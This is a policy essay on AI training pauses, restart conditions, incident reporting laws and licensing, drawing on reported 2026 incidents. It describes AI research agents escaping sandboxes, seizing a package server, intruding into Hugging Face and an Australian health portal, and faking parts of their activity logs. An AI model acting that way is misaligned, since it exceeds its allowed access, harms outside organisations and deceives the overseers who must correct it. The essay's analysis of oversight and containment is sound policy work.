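The main reason to pause is that a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists, while isolation and monitoring take weeks to build. OpenAI's research model was already searching for ways around its limits during training. If a laboratory can't contain such a model, further training makes the problem worse. A pause also gives software maintainers time to repair the flaws that earlier models found.

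Competitors may use a pause to catch up. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier. Fortune (2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build tools to slow development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as believing that none of them can risk slowing down alone.

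The longer a pause lasts, the more of a developer's lead it uses up. If the leading American models are about four months ahead of the best open model, a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of that lead. A pause as long as the one that began in 2014 would be more than nine times as long as the lead itself. Other American companies are closer behind, so even two weeks could matter in the competition among them, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused that summer and both remained at the front.

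Defenders would also have to wait for better tools. GPT-6 Cyber was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building Linux exploits, so a delay would have postponed a gain, though defenders could have kept using the older models in the meantime. A short delay does little harm where maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, but more where they could have fixed newly found flaws immediately.

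A more serious objection is that general training produces much of the same skill. A pause that covered only attack models would have stopped GPT-6 Cyber but not Astra, though the two solved about the same number of Irregular's challenges. It would mainly have prevented OpenAI from creating another set of weights that rarely refuses to attack. That is worth doing while the company's security is poor, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. A permanent halt to attack-model training alone would therefore achieve too little to outweigh its drawbacks. Laboratories should instead be ready to pause any run, whatever its purpose, when the model may be too capable for the environment around it.

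### What should have to happen before a restart?

The best condition for ending a pause is one that the people whose work has stopped can meet themselves. Anthropic's engineers could repair an exercise and submit it for certification, and OpenAI's researchers could move their work to a more secure environment, so both groups had a reason to improve their safeguards quickly. A tuberculosis researcher has no such incentive, because the work can't resume until officials finish their own task, however safe the laboratory is.

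The condition should also address why the work stopped. After an escape, a laboratory should have to explain how the model got out and what else it did, then show that the same methods no longer work. OpenAI repaired the package server in early July but did not meet the other requirements.

Someone outside the project should decide whether the conditions for restarting have been met. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the companies' pauses a good first step but said the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A laboratory could write down its restart conditions on the day it stops and give an outside reviewer evidence that it has met them before it resumes. This need not add much delay to a short pause, since the reviewer could check each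 safeguard as the staff finished it.

A pause ordered by a government needs a deadline that has consequences for officials as well as researchers. Officials could stop a wide range of projects for 60 days while experts reviewed them. After that, any project the experts had not identified as dangerous would resume under its previous safety rules, even if the new policy was late.

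## What law could bind private laboratories?

The July 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research is a condition of federal funding, so it does not bind companies that take no federal money. Investors and customers fund the leading AI laboratories, so a funding agency cannot block their attack models by withholding money. Any rule that binds these laboratories has to come from a statute, a contract or a court.

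### The gap in the biological rules

The U.S. Government's July policy acknowledges the gap in a footnote, which says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute and that a group of agencies will explore rules for privately funded work.

In the meantime, a university with any federal life-science funding must check all its research against the policy's definitions. Once a year it must report any privately funded project that falls into the dangerous or potentially dangerous class. But the ban covers only federal money, so the policy does not forbid the university to use a donor's money for an experiment the government may not fund. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar oversight. Refusing may count against them if they later apply for a federal grant or contract, but that does not deter a company that never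 intends to apply.

The government left the same gap in its rules on made-to-order DNA, which somebody could use to assemble a virus. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A privately funded laboratory may still buy from a supplier that screens nothing and can therefore charge less. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Bills in both chambers of Congress would create one, but neither has passed.

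The select agent rules cover privately funded work because Congress applied them to anyone who possesses a listed pathogen. A start-up, a university and an army laboratory must all register before they hold anthrax bacteria. No federal statute imposes a similar requirement on those who hold AI models.

### Which rules reach a model that stays inside the company?

A law that applies only when a company releases a model would have done nothing about OpenAI's internal research model.

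| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but companies have to report very few incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, with the same narrow definition of an incident |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Probably not before the model goes on the market |
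| US executive order on early access | Framework finished but unpublished | Only if the company volunteers the model |
| Export-control directive of 12 June | Lifted on 30 June | Yes, but only for foreign staff |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training and any later retraining. This helps the law cover attack models made with a short extra run, like GPT-5.6-Cyber, because their totals include all the computing used to train the parent model. The maliciously retrained gpt-oss probably fell below the threshold, and a small model trained to write jailbreaks certainly would.

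California requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework that covers its internal use of models and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the developer does not need state approval for a training run.

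The law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company decides what goes in it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

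New York amended its RAISE Act in March to match most of California's definitions. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, describes two important additions. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which California's agency largely cannot do. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, amounts that would be too small to affect OpenAI much.

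The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates products. A company that sells a model with systemic risk must secure it and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand information, test a model and restrict its availability. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web points out that OpenAI never put its research model on the market, so the reporting duty may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

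The EU also has a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code is stricter than the Act on some points. For example, it asks for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But it is voluntary, and it can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. The EU has a stronger case for applying the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the intrusion and which OpenAI was launching at the time. Still, OpenAI could argue that a copy without safeguards in a test environment was not the product it sold.

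On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. A developer may ask about a model still under development, but the 30 days depend on a planned release, which a model built only for internal research does not have.

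### The export-control directive

Ten days after the president signed that order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the directive that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The directive barred foreign users, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

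The directive applied inside the company through a doctrine called deemed export. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this is a strained basis for the directive. A user can potentially get controlled information from an AI model, but the Commerce Department has said that potential access doesn't count as a release. The department could instead have put the models themselves on its control list, but the list had no category for model weights because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have added one.

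The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after federal researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". It attached conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now controls the release of new models without authority from Congress and under rules the public cannot see. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but Anthropic also objected to the process. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent procedure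 set out in a statute.

The government also focused on who could use GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on, when the danger was in OpenAI's own tests, which ran the same model without them. On the day OpenAI limited the model's launch, the company's agents took control of the package server inside its research systems. Around the time the administration approved the broad release, the agents got back onto the internet. A ban on foreign users would not have helped, because an American engineer could have kept the tests going.

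### What must a laboratory report?

A laboratory that loses a select agent must tell the government immediately, even if it later finds the missing vial. It must do the same if an agent gets past the main containment barriers or exposes a worker, even if nobody falls ill, and then file a full report within seven days. Texas A&M University agreed to pay a $1 million penalty in 2008 after failing to report a worker's Brucella infection.

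SB 53 requires far less. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury
- a model causes a catastrophe, for example a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage
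- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe

Under this definition, OpenAI would not have to report the theft of GPT-6 Cyber's weights until somebody got hurt, whereas a biologist who lost a vial of anthrax bacteria would have to report it the same day.

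At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency services office, said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The law excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers one explanation for Snow's conclusion, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, is a test of hacking. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. METR published this more than two weeks after Snow spoke. The state would still have to show that the deception had made a catastrophe materially more likely, so Snow may have been right. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating.

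New York will require reports within 72 hours. Since it uses the same four categories, it will hear sooner about the same few incidents.

With no duty to report, OpenAI disclosed incidents at very different speeds. It told Hugging Face about its role on 20 July, a day after the alert that led to the discovery. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's research models entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

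Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian parliament. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government may require AI companies to report such breaches under laws planned for 2027. SB 53 would not have required a report, because the breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

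In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This wording would probably cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases, and the word "could" might also bring in near misses. OpenAI asked in the last days of the legislative session, which left lawmakers little time to act.

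Even under OpenAI's wording, if the time limit starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't look for incidents never has to report them. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it searched its old evaluation runs. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report about OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website in May, a case not previously public. A good law would therefore require companies to keep records of their agents' actions and, after one escape, to search those records for others.

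The escape itself should also trigger the report, as it does for a select agent. A company would have 24 hours to report that a model had broken into a system without permission, or that weights had left the company's control, and would tell the affected organisation at the same time. It could list minor cases, such as a model getting around a limit on its web tool, in a quarterly report. The number of reports should be manageable, since Anthropic's search found only a handful of break-ins.

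The agency that receives the reports needs the power to investigate them. METR and Redwood Research had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An official with subpoena power would not have to accept such terms, and Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI.

### Licences, lawsuits and contracts

Under a reporting law, officials learn of an escape only after it has happened. To prevent one, the government could license the laboratory, as Canada does for work with pathogens. The licence would have to cover the company as a whole, because there are too many training runs to license each one. It could set conditions on containment, staff and the storage of weights, and inspectors could check compliance at any time, including before a model has a name or a release date.

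Under a licensing system, officials could favour companies they like, which is a reasonable fear given the secrecy of the present framework. An agency could also take months to approve a change that engineers need in a day. Free speech is another obstacle in the United States, where the constitution protects research papers and courts have not settled whether it protects the training of a model. Requiring a licence to run dangerous models without safeguards should be easier to defend in court than requiring one to publish.

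The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would license outside organisations to check laboratories rather than license the laboratories themselves. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. Each company's safety framework would have to cover decisions about internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days, with renewals. Those limits would prevent open-ended suspensions like the one tuberculosis researchers have faced since 2025.

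But "imminent catastrophic risk" is a high bar. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test, and an official with the same information would hardly have declared a catastrophe imminent. The bill would also stop states from making their own rules on incident reports, so a weak federal definition could leave New York unable to adopt a stronger one. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a second bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off a dangerous model. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

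Liability law needs no special definition to cover internal models, because a victim can sue over the harm whether or not the model was for sale. Criminal law is a poor fit, since the main American hacking statute requires intent and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would be easier to bring. But Hugging Face's losses are probably small compared with OpenAI's revenue, and a company that depends on AI laboratories as customers and partners may prefer not to sue them.

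On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property because of it. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry that the legislature regulated only last year. A narrower request, such as an order to test models only in verified isolation, would have a better chance.

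Contracts are the closest substitute for the grant condition. The government buys AI services, including from OpenAI for classified defence work. It could require every AI supplier to report escapes and admit inspectors to its internal research, much as the July policy makes universities report privately funded experiments. It could do this soon, without a new statute. The False Claims Act could also apply to a supplier that lied.

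Contract conditions are weaker than grant conditions because a company can give up a contract more easily than a university can give up its grants. The government can also abuse its purchasing power. The Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a dispute that the Center for American Progress traces to the company's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract. Contract conditions should therefore be public and the same for every supplier.

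A reporting law is the most urgent of these measures, because officials can't design sensible licences without knowing how often models escape. The government could impose the same duty sooner on companies that sell to it by writing it into their contracts. Once the reporting law is in place, any company that runs models rated Critical without their safeguards should need a licence.

### Government laboratories and other countries

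Most of these rules would not restrict intelligence agencies, which have obvious uses for attack models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Government biologists don't get such an exemption. In 2019 the CDC halted work on select agents at the army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, partly because the laboratory was not reliably decontaminating its wastewater. The CDC could do this because it is independent of the army. An AI regulator would need similar independence, and inspectors with security clearances. The NSA should not be the regulator, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and would probably want attack models of its own.

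American agencies have a procedure for deciding whether to report a software flaw to its maintainers or keep it for spying. It would apply to flaws that a government attack model found, but not to how the agency contained the model. It is also only a policy, which a president can change.

International law covers even less. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing pathogens as weapons and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so, though it has no inspectors. No treaty does the same for attack models. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw programs made primarily for hacking offences, but it exempts tools for authorised testing, and OpenAI presents its cyber models as such tools. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement, control exports of software designed to create or deliver intrusion tools.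 That description might fit GPT-6 Cyber better than a general model like Fable. But China does not belong to the arrangement, and export rules do little about a model that attacks foreign computers from a domestic server.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyberattacks. The norm is voluntary, and it would not have helped Australia in June, because no law required OpenAI to tell the American government what its model had done.
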